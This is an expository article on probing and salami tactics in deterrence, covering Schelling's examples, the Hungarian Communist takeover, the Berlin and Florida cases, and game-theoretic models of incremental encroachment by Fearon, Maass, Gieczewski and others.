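# Probing and Salami Tactics Against Untested Deterrent Thresholds

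## What are probing and salami tactics?

Probing and salami tactics are ways of encroaching on a party that has threatened to retaliate, using steps too small to provoke retaliation. A state that would not dare to invade its neighbour may still move a border fence a few metres, or stop a convoy for an afternoon and blame a junior officer. Most of the vocabulary for such moves comes from the Cold War, but the logic applies wherever one party restrains another by a threat, such as between a landlord and a tenant or between software agents that deal with each other repeatedly.

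The best-known illustration comes from "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). A parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which hardly counts as going in. If nobody objects, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. Then he walks about at the same depth, and then goes a little deeper, arguing that he keeps coming back and it averages out. Before long the parent is shouting to him not to swim out of sight.

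The parent's order, backed by whatever scolding might follow, is a *deterrent*: a threat meant to stop another party from acting by making the act do that party more harm than good. The parent is the *defender*, the side whose threat is being tested. The child is the *prober*, the side that commits small violations to gain something, to learn where the limit lies, or both. That limit is the *threshold*, the size or kind of violation at which the defender would carry out the threat. Each small advance towards or past it is a *slice*. If the parent had said "no deeper than your knees", that would have been a *red line*, a threshold the defender has announced. "The water" sounded like a red line but didn't specify how much contact with the water would count as a violation.

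Schelling thought that most commitments have this weakness. Some are vague on purpose. For example, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, indicated that the United States might respond to an attack on the island of Quemoy, depending on whether it looked like the prelude to an attack on Formosa (Taiwan). Others are vague because nobody can define them fully. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray over its border, even if it considers the border sacred. He wrote that there is always "some threshold below which the commitment is just not operative", and usually neither side knows exactly where it is.

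### The Hungarian salami

The term "salami tactics" comes from Hungarian party politics. In the November 1945 election the Smallholders' Party won 56 per cent of the vote and the Communists 17, but less than three years later the Communists ran the country. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, explained how in a February 1952 address to a party training course, published in English as *How we took over Hungary* (Rakosi, 1952). He recalled that the party "measured possible reactions carefully" before each demand and opened with modest claims, so that its opponents had no reason to unite. It first asked for government control of the banks, and only later for nationalisation of the largest ones. In industry it asked for the mines, then for the big machine factories and foundries, proceeding in four or five phases over several years.

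The Communists used salami tactics against the Smallholders' Party. In March 1946, after more than 40,000 demonstrators had marched in Budapest, the party gave in to a Communist demand and expelled 21 of its own deputies as reactionaries. More members were expelled, singly and in groups, until the Smallholder prime minister resigned while abroad and the party broke up. Rákosi called this cutting out the reactionaries "in slices".

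Rákosi told the story after he had won, and winners tend to overstate their foresight. Mazower (1998), in *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, argues that commentators imposed the pattern on eastern Europe in hindsight, and that the takeovers were more muddled and opportunistic than the phrase suggests. The image does predate the speech. Popik, in *Salami Tactics*, reproduces a dictionary citation from *Time* magazine of 9 June 1947, "Rakosi has eaten the last of the salami". So people in Budapest saw the takeover as piecemeal at the time, which is some evidence for the pattern but very little evidence that it was planned. Small steps may have helped, but the Smallholders also gave way because Rákosi had a large force behind him. The Soviet army had occupied the country, and his party had sole control of the security police from the day the police force was founded.

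### A definition in four parts

Scholars used the phrase "salami tactics" loosely for decades. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines it for the study of international politics in terms of rivalry, faits accomplis, limited scope and possible repetition.

Rivalry means a sustained contest between the same parties, in which each counts the other's gain as its own loss. Minor acts matter more in a rivalry because they may lead to further acts. A *fait accompli* is a change made without the defender's consent, such as a new fortification, a longer patrol route, or an occupied strip of land, which the defender must then accept or try to reverse. Limited scope means that the prober keeps each change small enough that it doesn't expect major retaliation. The defender dislikes the loss, but reversing it would hurt the defender more than accepting it.

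Repetition needs the most care, because Maass requires only the prospect of it. A prober may have a campaign mapped out from the start, or may simply notice after one success that another is available. Mazower's objection therefore does less damage than it seems to: an opportunist with broad ambitions can practise salami tactics perfectly well. Nor does the definition require success, since it describes a policy and not an outcome. (Maass goes on to model when the policy pays, and draws five conditions from the model.)

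Rákosi's own case does not fit the definition well. The Smallholders expelled their own deputies under pressure, as the Communists had demanded, so the expulsions were a concession rather than a fait accompli.

### Probe, slice and demand

A *probe* is a limited violation made mainly to learn how the defender responds, and easy to withdraw or disown. Schelling's examples are a halted convoy and a flight across a border. If the defender resists, the prober calls the violation an accident or blames a subordinate for acting without authority, which calms the defender and spares the prober an open retreat. The Berlin crisis of 1958 included a clear example. On 10 November the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said in a speech that East Germany should take over control of access to the city, and the US government said nothing officially. Four days later Soviet personnel held three US Army trucks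 on the motorway outside Berlin for eight and a half hours, which gained them nothing except knowledge. George and Smoke (1974), in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, interpret the incident as the Soviet leaders "dipping a second toe in the water", and the American general commanding NATO forces in Europe interpreted it in much the same way at the time.

A prober takes a slice in order to keep it. The prober may also learn something by taking it, but would want it even without learning anything. A *coercive demand* is a request for a concession, backed by a threat if the defender refuses. Unlike a slice, it does not change the situation by itself.

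A slice succeeds if the defender does nothing, whereas a demand fails unless the prober then carries out its threat. The political scientist Oran Young called the fait accompli "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate". In *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, Jackson (2016) uses Young's phrase in arguing that many such moves involve no coercion. His example is Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which President Nasser carried out in a single step and without threatening anyone. Demands are also harder to frame. Schelling pointed out that a threat meant to make someone act, which he named *compellence*, needs a deadline and a stated amount, since "Go back" leaves open how far. A fait accompli needs no such terms, and the record suggests that states recognise this advantage. Maass cites a finding by Dan Altman that, since the First World War, territory has changed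 hands about nine times as often through a fait accompli as through a threat.

Demands can also be made gradually. *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Levy 2008) describes Hitler's policy between the Rhineland crisis and the invasion of Poland as a series of specific demands, each backed by an open or tacit ultimatum and limited so as to weaken the defenders' motive to resist. Rákosi's method also relied on gradual demands. Salami tactics in Maass's sense require both gradualism and a fait accompli, so gradual demands alone don't qualify.

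At the time, the defender often cannot tell whether a move is a probe or a salami slice, and the side making it may not have decided. If an overflight meant as a probe goes unchallenged, it becomes a precedent and then a claimed right of passage. Even when the defender reverses a slice, the side that tried it learns how much the defender cares about that spot, as Maass notes.

### How the prober reads the commitment

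George and Smoke drew similar distinctions from the defender's side. They studied eleven cases in which American deterrence failed between 1948 and 1962 and sorted them by what the challenger did. In Levy's summary of their typology, the challenger's choice of action depends on how it interprets the defender's commitment.

If the commitment looks weak, the challenger attempts a fait accompli and takes what it wants in one move. An ambiguous commitment calls for a *limited probe*: the challenger creates a crisis that it can control and reverse, and so forces the defender to show what the commitment covers. Levy's examples are China's behaviour in the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. (The Wall is an odd member of the class. It may have been reversible in its first days, but it stood for twenty-eight years, and in the terms used above it ended as a slice.)

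A challenger uses *controlled pressure* when it has no doubt about the defender's commitment and looks for a local advantage that will make that commitment too awkward to honour. The Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 is the model case. Schelling's landlord applies the same principle when he turns off a tenant's water and electricity and waits for the family to leave, rather than removing them by force. No single day of a blockade is much worse than the day before, so the defender has no obvious moment to respond with force.

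George and Smoke define a fait accompli more broadly than Maass does, including a single large seizure as well as a small one. It is also the only tactic in their typology that occurs at a definite time. Probes and pressure continue for weeks or months, and deterrence failed in stages in nearly all of the eleven cases. A gradual failure gives the defender some warning, but it also lets the challenger correct its tactics along the way.

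### The threat as a repeated game

The repeated *prisoner's dilemma* is the usual mathematical model of a standing threat. In each round the prober and the defender both choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives their points for one round, with the prober's first.

| | Defender cooperates | Defender defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Prober cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
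| **Prober defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection is the better choice whatever the other side does. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

Repetition makes a threat possible. Let a point in the next round be worth $\delta$ of a point now, with $\delta$ somewhere between 0 and 1; a patient player has a $\delta$ close to 1. The defender adopts a *trigger strategy*, a rule to cooperate until a specified violation occurs and then to punish. In the harshest version one defection by the prober brings defection in every later round. A prober who always cooperates then earns

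$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

A prober who defects gets 5 points immediately and at most 1 per round afterwards, for a total of at most $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation does at least as well whenever $\delta \geq 1/2$. At $\delta = 0.9$, cooperation yields 30 points and defection at most 14. The threat of punishment is also credible, because against a prober who now defects every round, the defender earns 1 per round by punishing and 0 by continuing to cooperate.

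If the threat of punishment works, the prober cooperates and the punishment never happens. After a thousand rounds, the record shows only mutual cooperation. The record would be identical if the prober had behaved the same way towards a defender who would have cooperated no matter what. Schelling made the same observation about a *tripwire*, an arrangement that makes a response likely once a certain point is crossed: "if the threat works the thing never goes off". A long peace is therefore poor evidence about the threat that may have kept it. A threshold that no past violation has reached is an *untested threshold*, and neither side has evidence of where it lies. Even the defender may not know, because it has never had to decide.

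### Violations of every size

In the game above, the prober can be unsure whether the defender would punish, but there is only one thing to punish. The smallest possible violation is also the largest. Slicing is therefore impossible, and a model with two actions will miss it altogether. (A lenient defender who overlooks one defection in ten does let it back in, with frequency taking the place of size.)

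Suppose instead that the prober chooses a violation of size $x$, from 0 (full cooperation) to 1 (full defection). While the defender cooperates, the prober earns $3 + 2x$ a round and the defender earns $3 - 3x$. These payoffs match the table at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The defender still plays a trigger strategy, but it ignores small violations, as governments do with incidents caused by drunken soldiers. It punishes permanently once $x$ exceeds some threshold $t$.

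With $t = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.9$, full defection is still worth 14 points to the prober, against 30 for full cooperation, so the deterrent against open attack is as strong as before. But a prober who commits a violation of exactly 0.2 in every round earns 3.4 each time, or 34 in all, and the defender's total falls from 30 to 24. The value of $t$ made no difference in the two-action game, because the defender punishes the same single act at every threshold from 0 up to just below 1. Here $t$ determines how much the prober can take without being punished, so a prober who does not know it has a reason to try to find it by probing.

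This prober only skims the same amount each round, without building on earlier gains. But land that is taken stays taken, and a child who has waded in to his waist starts the next step from there. If each violation adds to the ones before it, and the defender compares the new position only with the last one, ten steps of 0.1 take the prober from full cooperation to full defection, and no step exceeds the threshold of 0.2. A defender who measured from the starting point would have punished at the third step, when the total reached 0.3.

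## Why can a threat that stops a large attack fail against many small steps?

A defender who compares each new position only with the last one is easy to exploit. Tracking the total loss does not fully solve the problem, because after each slice is taken, the defender must still decide whether recovering it is worth a fight. It may know exactly how much it has lost and be willing to fight for the whole, yet find that no single slice is worth fighting over.

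### The defender's choice after one slice

Whether the defender responds depends on the value of the slice, what it would give up by responding, the chance that a response reverses the loss, and the later losses it expects if it lets the slice go. Maass combines these in a two-stage model in the appendix to *Salami Tactics*. First, the prober either leaves things as they are or gives up $c$ to take a slice worth $i$. The defender then either accepts the loss or gives up $r$ to retaliate. Retaliation reverses the slice with probability $v$ and inflicts a punishment $u$ on the prober. The prober expects a successful slice to bring further gains $x_P$, and the defender expects it to bring further losses $x_D$. The two figures can differ because the defender doesn't know the prober's plans.

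Accepting the slice costs the defender $i + x_D$. Retaliating costs it $r + (1-v)(i + x_D)$, since the attempt at reversal may fail. The defender therefore accepts whenever

$$r > v(i + x_D),$$

that is, whenever retaliation costs more than it can expect to save. If $a$ is the chance that the defender accepts, the prober goes ahead when

$$(1 - v(1-a))(i + x_P) > c + (1-a)u.$$

The left side is the prober's present and future gain, multiplied by the chance of keeping it. The right side is the cost of the slice plus the expected punishment. If the prober is sure of acceptance, the condition simplifies to $i + x_P > c$.

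Each of Maass's five conditions for salami tactics makes one of these inequalities easier to satisfy. The defender is more likely to accept the loss of a slice if it would lose a lot by retaliating (high $r$), if reversal is unlikely (low $v$), and if it has little fear of further losses (low $x_D$). The prober is more willing to start if it would lose little by taking the slice (low $c$) and if the slice opens the way to more (high $x_P$).

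Maass also merges the two inequalities into one, $r > v(c + x_D - x_P)$, which contains all five quantities. The merged version follows from the other two but can't replace them. A slice that costs 10 to take and gains only 1 can satisfy it if retaliation is expensive enough, and no sensible prober would take that slice. Merging also eliminates $i$, the size of the slice, which is the quantity the prober controls most directly. Rearranging the defender's condition instead gives

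$$i < \frac{r}{v} - x_D.$$

The defender's threshold is the cost of retaliation divided by its chance of success, minus the further losses the defender expects if it does nothing. If retaliation costs 20 and works four times in five, and the defender expects further losses of 10, it will accept any slice worth less than 15 and fight over anything larger. Its threat is therefore credible against a seizure of 50 but not against a seizure of 5, though its weapons and resolve are the same in both cases. If it expects further losses of 25, the threshold falls to zero and it will fight over any slice, so probers have good reason to make each seizure look like the last.

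A prober may also go ahead when it expects retaliation, provided that $(1-v)(i + x_P) > c + u$. This condition holds when the gains are large, the punishment is bearable, and reversal is unlikely. Maass explains Russia's annexation of Crimea this way.

His older example is the American annexation of Florida from Spain, in which US leaders worked on all five quantities. Spain was fighting rebellions across its American empire and might have lost everything in a war with the United States. John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state, increased the potential losses in December 1818 by threatening to recognise the rebel republics. Each slice took the United States little effort. In 1810 President Madison sent one agent to encourage an uprising in West Florida, local rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the district a month later. In 1818 General Andrew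 Jackson took every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine, leaving Spain with almost no base for recovering the rest. The US government disowned its agents, rebuked Jackson, and offered Spain a firm western border, giving up its claim to Texas in the treaty of 1819. Six years later Adams instructed his envoy in Mexico to ask about moving that border. Maass chose the case because it fits the model closely, so it illustrates the conditions but doesn't test them. Testing them would also require studying rivalries in which nobody tried salami tactics.

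### A stake of 100, taken in slices of 5

Suppose the defender holds something worth 100, and responding to a seizure always recovers whatever the prober has just taken but loses the defender 20. If the prober seizes all of it, the defender gains by responding, because it loses 20 and gets back 100. The prober can work out that the defender would respond, so it doesn't try.

If the prober instead takes something worth 100 in slices of 5, each response uses up 20 of the defender's resources to recover 5. If the prober then resumes, the defender is 15 worse off than if it had done nothing. Twenty such responses would use up 400, four times the value of what they protect. The defender therefore does better to let each slice go, and eventually loses all 100.

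A response that also ends the campaign is a different matter. Let $R$ be the value still exposed after the latest slice, and $p$ the chance that the prober would otherwise go on to take all of it. The response then pays when

$$5 + pR > 20.$$

| Slice just taken | Value still exposed ($R$) | Response pays if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 95 | 0.16 |
| 5th | 75 | 0.20 |
| 10th | 50 | 0.30 |
| 15th | 25 | 0.60 |
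| 17th | 15 | no value (breaks even at 1) |
| 18th | 10 | no value |

The defender has most to save at the beginning, when it has least evidence of what the prober intends. By the tenth slice it can hardly doubt that it faces a campaign, but half the stake has gone. But the required $p$ rises slowly, and a defender that has lost ten slices will surely put the chance that the campaign will continue above 0.30. If the defender believes a response would end the campaign, it should lose only the slices taken before it is convinced. Once $R$ falls below 15, a response isn't worthwhile even if the defender is certain the campaign will continue, so the prober can take the rest.

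The figure of 0.16 applies to a prober who, if it continues at all, will take everything. If an opportunist instead follows each success with one more attempt with probability $q$, the expected later losses are about $5q/(1-q)$, which exceeds 15 only if $q$ is above roughly 0.75. A defender can therefore justify resisting a prober with a plan at a much lower probability of further attempts than it would need against an opportunist. If the response has only an even chance of ending the campaign, the required $p$ at the first slice doubles to 0.32.

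In every version, the defender loses 20 by responding and recovers a slice worth 5, so responding is worthwhile only if it prevents later slices. If both sides know all the numbers, the defender won't respond to the twentieth slice, because nothing comes after it. The prober will therefore take the twentieth whatever the defender does about the nineteenth, so responding to the nineteenth isn't worthwhile either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier slice. To end a campaign, a response has to change something, such as the prober's means of continuing or its estimate of how much the defender is willing to bear.

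### When each slice also weakens the defender

The example assumes that responding reduces the defender's payoff by 20, however much land it has already lost. In practice, losing land usually makes that reduction larger, because land supplies soldiers, revenue and defensible ground. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models a contest in which every slice improves the prober's chances in a later war.

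Two states share a territory. In each round the prober announces a new division, and the defender either accepts it or goes to war. War ends the contest: the winner takes everything for good, and the defender pays a cost $k$ for fighting. In the simplest case the prober's chance of winning equals the share $s$ it held before its latest grab. Let the whole territory be worth 1 per round, and discount the future by $\delta$ as before. A defender who fights at once can expect

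$$\frac{1-s}{1-\delta} - k.$$

If it accepts a slice of size $z$ and fights in the next round, it loses $z/(1-\delta)$ through the smaller holding and the worse odds, but it saves $k(1-\delta)$ by putting off the cost of the war. The prober takes the largest slice for which the saving still covers the loss:

$$z = k(1-\delta)^2.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$ and $k = 2$, that is 0.02 of the territory. The defender is weaker in the next round, but the calculation is otherwise the same, and the prober takes another 0.02. If the two sides began with half each, fighting at the outset would have been worth $5 - 2 = 3$ to the defender. After ten slices, fighting is worth $3 - 2 = 1$. The process continues until the defender has nothing. Neither side has made a mistake or misjudged the other, because in this model both know everything from the start.

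Fearon compares this with a dispute over something that has no effect on military strength. There the prober takes $k(1-\delta)$, or 0.2 in the example, in a single slice and then stops. When losses do affect strength, the fear of growing weaker makes the defender firmer, and it refuses any slice larger than a tenth of that size. But after ten rounds the prober still has its 0.2, and it keeps taking more. Greater patience makes the slices thinner but never reduces them to zero. At $\delta = 0.99$, each is a hundredth as large.

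How far the slicing goes depends on how much the odds of winning a war change with territory. If a little more land makes victory much more likely, the side that starts ahead absorbs nearly all of the other, even if the weaker side proposes the divisions. If the odds change only gently, the process stops at a roughly even split. In that case, the defender loses land faster than fighting strength, so each concession makes war more attractive relative to conceding again. The model also predicts that the slicing will be peaceful, but Maass cites Thomas Chadefaux's finding that this prediction can fail when the two sides value the future differently.

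Schwarz and Sonin (2004, published in a journal in 2008), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, replace the slices of land with a stream of payments. The defender, who is weaker, pays the aggressor just enough at each moment to make war and waiting equally attractive to it. Every payment strengthens the aggressor, so the payments have to rise. In one of their examples, war would bring the aggressor 1 per period if it had received nothing, and $1 + b/(1+b)$ if it was already receiving $b$. The payments rise towards about 1.62, the level at which the payment equals what war would bring. When each unit lost hurts as much as the last, such a stream can always keep the peace. The defender sets the amounts and keeps the whole benefit of avoiding war, whereas in Fearon's model the prober sets them and gets the benefit.

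The peace can break down if losses hurt more as they mount. In another of Schwarz and Sonin's examples, war always brings the aggressor 2 more than it currently receives, so no payment satisfies it. Each further unit of loss hurts about 2.7 times as much as the one before. The defender can foresee payments it would find unbearable, so no peaceful arrangement can last.

### When the slices belong to different victims

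The discussion so far has assumed that one defender owns everything at stake. In Hungary the slices were people and parties, and each had to judge whether an attack on another concerned it. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models this judgement. The title alludes to the pastor Martin Niemöller's lines about staying silent while the Nazis came for one group after another.

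An attacker can target two victims in turn, at a cost $c$ per attack. Everyone knows that it values the first victim more, but only the attacker knows how much it values either one. In the paper's main numerical example, the attacker beats a lone victim with probability 0.8 and two victims together with probability 0.2. Being conquered is a loss of 1 to a victim, and fighting is a further loss of 0.4. A victim that fights alone therefore expects to lose $0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2$, which is more than it would lose by surrendering. If the two fight together, each expects to lose $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$, which is less than it would lose by surrendering.

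The second victim, the bystander, sees whether the first resists before deciding whether to join in. This removes the usual collective action problem, in which each party would fight if it could rely on the other. If the bystander knew it was next, it would join, so the first victim would resist and the attacker could not defeat them one at a time. Slicing therefore depends here on the bystander's doubt about whether it is next, whereas in Fearon's model it succeeds without any uncertainty.

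The bystander stays out if it puts the chance of being next at 0.6 or less. When the attacker expects the first victim to surrender, an attack reveals only that this victim was worth the cost. If the attacker's possible valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the bystander is worth attacking too is

$$\frac{1-c}{1+c}.$$

This value is 0.82 when the cost is 0.1, and the bystander joins. When the cost rises to 0.4, the value falls to 0.43 and the bystander stays out. The first victim then surrenders, and the attacker targets the bystander next if doing so is also worthwhile.

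Under the formula, attacks can become more likely when the attacker loses more by attacking. If that loss is small, a bystander sees an attack on a neighbour as the start of a campaign. If it is large, or the attack is shocking, the bystander infers that the attacker must have had a special grievance against that neighbour. In the example, when the loss is between 0.2 and 0.25, the victims would unite, so no one attacks. Just above 0.25, the probability of a first attack jumps from zero to 94 per cent, and the probability that the attacker goes on to attack the bystander from zero to 56 per cent.

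The size of the jump depends on an assumption about what the victims expect of each other. Above 0.25 there is still an equilibrium in which both would fight, so nobody attacks. Che and colleagues mostly assume that the victims settle on the outcome best for the attacker. They find the same jump at 0.25 when the victims' response is uncertain instead, though with fewer attacks at higher costs. They illustrate the model with historical cases, including Munich and Rákosi's Hungary, but don't test it against data.

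Anything that makes the first victim look like a special case helps the attacker. A long-standing territorial claim has this effect, as does rhetoric that emphasizes it, such as Hitler's rhetoric about the ethnic Germans of the Sudetenland. The victims' best response is to persuade others that their fates are linked.

Treaties can strengthen or weaken deterrence. At an attack cost of 0.2, the two victims would unite and deter every attacker if there were no treaty. But if the attacker and the bystander sign a non-aggression pact, with a penalty of 0.05 for whichever of them breaks it, the bystander has less to fear and more to lose by joining in, so it stays out. On the assumption that favours the attacker, the first victim then faces attack with probability 0.96, and the bystander, which the pact was supposed to protect, with probability 0.56. A collective-defence treaty between the victims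 can instead bring the bystander in. At an attack cost of 0.4, a desertion penalty of just over 0.17 is enough to do this, even though the bystander's estimate of the danger has not changed. But protection that applies only later can isolate the first victim, because a bystander that expects allies to help when its own turn comes has less reason to act now.

### Should a far-sighted defender always resist the first slice?

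When the defender resists at once, the most value is still at stake and the defender is at its strongest. In the example, a one-in-six chance that the incident begins a campaign is enough to justify the cost. But most border incidents don't begin one. If one in ten does, responding to the first slice saves an average of $5 + 0.1 \times 95 = 14.5$ and costs 20, even if the response always works. A state with long borders and many neighbours would lose heavily by always resisting at once.

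The defender in Fearon's model already takes every future loss into account. It gives way because the only alternative is a war over everything, which it would rather fight a round later. If it could commit in advance to fight over any slice, it would do much better, since in the simplest version of the model the prober also prefers the existing division to a war. But once a slice is gone, the defender no longer wants to start that war.

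The rule works better when the prober can't divide its gains into small steps. Fearon finds that if territory comes in fixed lots, a sufficiently patient defender will fight rather than surrender even the smallest one. The same holds if a small concession would cause a sudden jump in the prober's military power, as the loss of a river line or a commanding height might. The prober then leaves the status quo alone unless it prefers war, in which case the two sides fight.

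A defender can also make its response smaller. Schwarz and Sonin note that a manager who can only dismiss a worker has less hold over that worker than one who can impose minor penalties. They give the example of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who blackmailed Louis XV with secret papers about a planned invasion of Britain. Publishing them all would have ruined d'Eon too, so the king ignored the threat until d'Eon printed a pamphlet containing a few scraps. France then granted d'Eon an allowance and permission to stay in England. In their model, an aggressor who would lose by an all-out war can extract nothing by threatening one, but can extract a great deal if it can take steps that carry only a small risk of war. The model has many equilibria, so it shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't predict it. Similar reasoning applies to a defender. If it loses 4 by responding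 and recovers a slice worth 5, it is better off whatever the prober does next.

When the only available response is a large one, the defender has to guess what the prober wants. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, treats Britain in the 1930s as an example of this problem, in which a declining state faces a rising one whose aims it doesn't know. Concessions are better than war if those aims are limited, but if they are unlimited, the declining state should fight soon, before it gets weaker.

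## What do the two sides learn from an unanswered probe?

The prober has to guess too, because it doesn't know how much the defender will tolerate. An unanswered probe looks like good evidence. A defender who ignored a violation of 0.2 must have a threshold of at least 0.2. The prober can rule out any defender with a lower threshold, so it expects more tolerance than it did before. The obvious next step is a larger violation, then an even larger one. Schelling's child seems to reason this way at the water's edge.

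The prober learns something from the defender's lack of response, but in the simplest model of the problem, this information gives it no reason to ask for more.

### Why the best demand can stay the same

The model comes from economics. Tirole's *From Bottom of the Barrel to Cream of the Crop* (2016) studies repeated relationships in which only the most willing partners remain over time. Gieczewski's *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (2023) restates the model in a form that also fits a crisis between states.

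In each round the prober demands or takes an amount $x$. If the defender tolerates this, the prober gains $x$, the defender loses $x$, and a new round begins. If the defender refuses, the relationship ends permanently, for example in a war or a resignation. After that, the prober gains nothing and the defender loses $t$ every round. The defender therefore tolerates any steady demand up to $t$, which is its threshold. Only the defender knows $t$. As in the repeated game described earlier, the prober only skims an amount each round, so its gains don't accumulate.

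Suppose $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A demand of $x$ succeeds with probability $1-x$, so it brings the prober $x(1-x)$ on average. The best demand is 1/2, which brings 1/4.

If the defender accepts, the prober knows that $t$ is at least 1/2. A new demand of $x \ge 1/2$ now succeeds with probability $2(1-x)$ and brings $2x(1-x)$ on average.

| Demand | Average gain before any acceptance | Average gain after the defender accepts 0.5 |
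|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Acceptance doubles every figure and leaves their order unchanged, so the best demand is still 1/2. A prober considering a slightly larger demand weighs the extra gain from defenders who would still accept against the loss from those who would now refuse. Defenders with thresholds below 1/2 would refuse either demand, so ruling them out doesn't change the comparison.

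Starting low and working up doesn't help either. If demands never fall, the defender gains nothing by waiting for a lower one, so it stays exactly as long as the current demand is no higher than $t$. A round with demand $x$ then brings the prober $x(1-x)$ on average, as judged at the outset, whatever the earlier demands were. A prober who asked for 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before 0.5 would average 0.09, 0.16, 0.21 and 0.24 in the first four rounds, when it could have averaged 0.25 in each by starting at 0.5. If the prober faced many defenders that were all alike, as copies of an AI agent are, testing a few expendable ones first would be worthwhile, but here it faces only one.

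The prober's best plan, then, is to make a single large demand and repeat it forever. Half of all defenders refuse at once and the rest never do. Committing to a schedule of demands in advance would not help a prober that is at least as patient as the defender. If the defender is more patient, a prober that could commit would make high demands early and promise low ones later to keep the defender in the relationship.

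This is very different from probing in gradually larger steps. If Tirole's assumptions held everywhere, a prober whose earlier probe had gone unanswered would have no reason to push harder.

### Why small shocks bring the escalation back

One of those assumptions is that the defender's threshold never moves. Gieczewski lets it vary slightly from round to round by adding a random shock. A government might find a concession harder to accept just before an election, or a worker might receive a better outside offer one month than the next. The defender knows that round's shock when it responds, but the prober must choose its demand without knowing it. In the simplest version, the defender considers only the current round and accepts if the demand plus the shock is at most $t$.

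Suppose the prober has narrowed the defender's threshold to between 0.5 and 1, and shocks range from −0.05 to +0.05, with every value in each range equally likely. A demand of 0.45 is then safe, because even the worst shock makes it feel like 0.50 to the defender. A demand of 0.46 fails only if the threshold is below 0.51, which has a probability of 1 in 50, and the shock is large enough to push the demand past that threshold, which has an average probability of 1 in 20 for such defenders. Raising the demand from 0.45 to 0.46 therefore increases the prober's gain by about 2 per cent and carries a 0.1 per cent risk of rupture.

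Without shocks, the safe demand would be 0.50. Raising it to 0.51 would gain 2 per cent but lose the 2 per cent of defenders whose thresholds lie between 0.50 and 0.51. The prober in Tirole's model holds back because the gain only matches the loss. With shocks, an increase of $y$ risks rupture with probability $10y^2$, as long as $y$ is no more than 0.1. Halving the increase halves the gain but quarters the risk, so a small enough increase is always worthwhile.

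Rupture also ends all future gains, so a 0.1 per cent risk is more serious than it sounds. At $\delta = 0.9$, a steady 0.45 per round is worth 4.5 in total, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it lowers the expected total by about 0.0045. The higher demand gains the prober 0.01 in the current round alone, so it is still worthwhile. At $\delta = 0.99$, the total is 45 and the expected loss is about 0.045, so an increase of 0.01 for one round is no longer worthwhile, although an increase of 0.001 is. As in Fearon's model, a more patient prober takes thinner slices but doesn't stop taking them.

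The prober learns almost nothing from a single acceptance here. When the defender accepts 0.46 once, the probability that its threshold is below 0.51 falls from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. After twenty acceptances in a row, that probability is below 0.9 per cent. By then 0.46 is nearly as safe as 0.45 was at the start, and the prober has much the same reason to try 0.47 as it originally had to try 0.46.

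Gieczewski proves that this process has no stopping point when the defender considers only the present. In the example, the demand eventually reaches at least 0.95, and every defender, however tolerant, refuses at some point. Fearon's defender also loses ground gradually, but peacefully, because each loss leaves it less able to fight. Gieczewski's defender does not weaken, and the prober eventually pushes it into a rupture that neither side wanted.

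### Slow skimming and sudden jumps

If thresholds are spread evenly, the prober's first demand is close to the single best one, about 1/2 in the example, and later increases are small. In Gieczewski's slides from December 2023 this is "one big initial cut" followed by skimming. He also gives an approximate formula for the probability of rupture in each round during the skimming. It applies when the prober finds out after each round what the shock was, and when shocks are small or the prober is patient:

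$$\eta h\,\frac{(1-\delta)^2}{(ht-\delta)^2}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the largest shock, $t$ is the lowest threshold the defender might still have, and $h$ measures how tightly the possible thresholds are packed just above $t$. For thresholds spread evenly up to 1, $h = 1/(1-t)$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $t = 0.6$, the probability of rupture in each round is about 0.35 per cent if $\delta = 0.9$ and about 0.005 per cent if $\delta = 0.99$. Rupture is still certain eventually, but an observer could watch the relationship for decades without seeing any sign of danger.

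The pattern changes if defenders come in two kinds, one touchy and one tolerant, with few in between. The prober starts with small demands, and each one that goes unanswered rules out some of the touchy defenders. Once it has ruled out enough of them, it accepts the risk that it faces one of the remaining touchy defenders and jumps to a demand that only a tolerant one would accept. A long period of minor encroachment can therefore end in a sudden crisis even though nothing outside the relationship has changed.

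### Does a far-sighted defender stop it?

A defender may refuse a demand it could tolerate because it expects worse demands later. How much this restrains the prober depends on whether the prober can commit in advance to a schedule of demands.

If it can, rupture is still certain whenever the prober is strictly more patient than the defender. A harsh demand planned for round 100 gives the defender a reason to quit in round 50, but an impatient defender gives that demand little weight so far in advance. If the defender is at least as patient as the prober, early departures hurt the prober enough that it stops short, and some defenders stay forever.

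A prober who can't commit has a different worry, which is that the defender may refuse even a tiny increase because it could be the start of something much worse. Gieczewski constructs a two-round example in which the prober, if nobody has quit, is torn between a gentle final demand and a severe one. If an increase in the first round makes even a few of the touchiest defenders quit, the prober chooses the severe demand. Defenders know this and react sharply to the smallest increase, so the prober may decide not to try one. A red line can therefore hold even though the first step across it is trivial. But the defender has to see exactly what the prober intended, and the line becomes less clear if the defender can't tell a deliberate increase from an accident.

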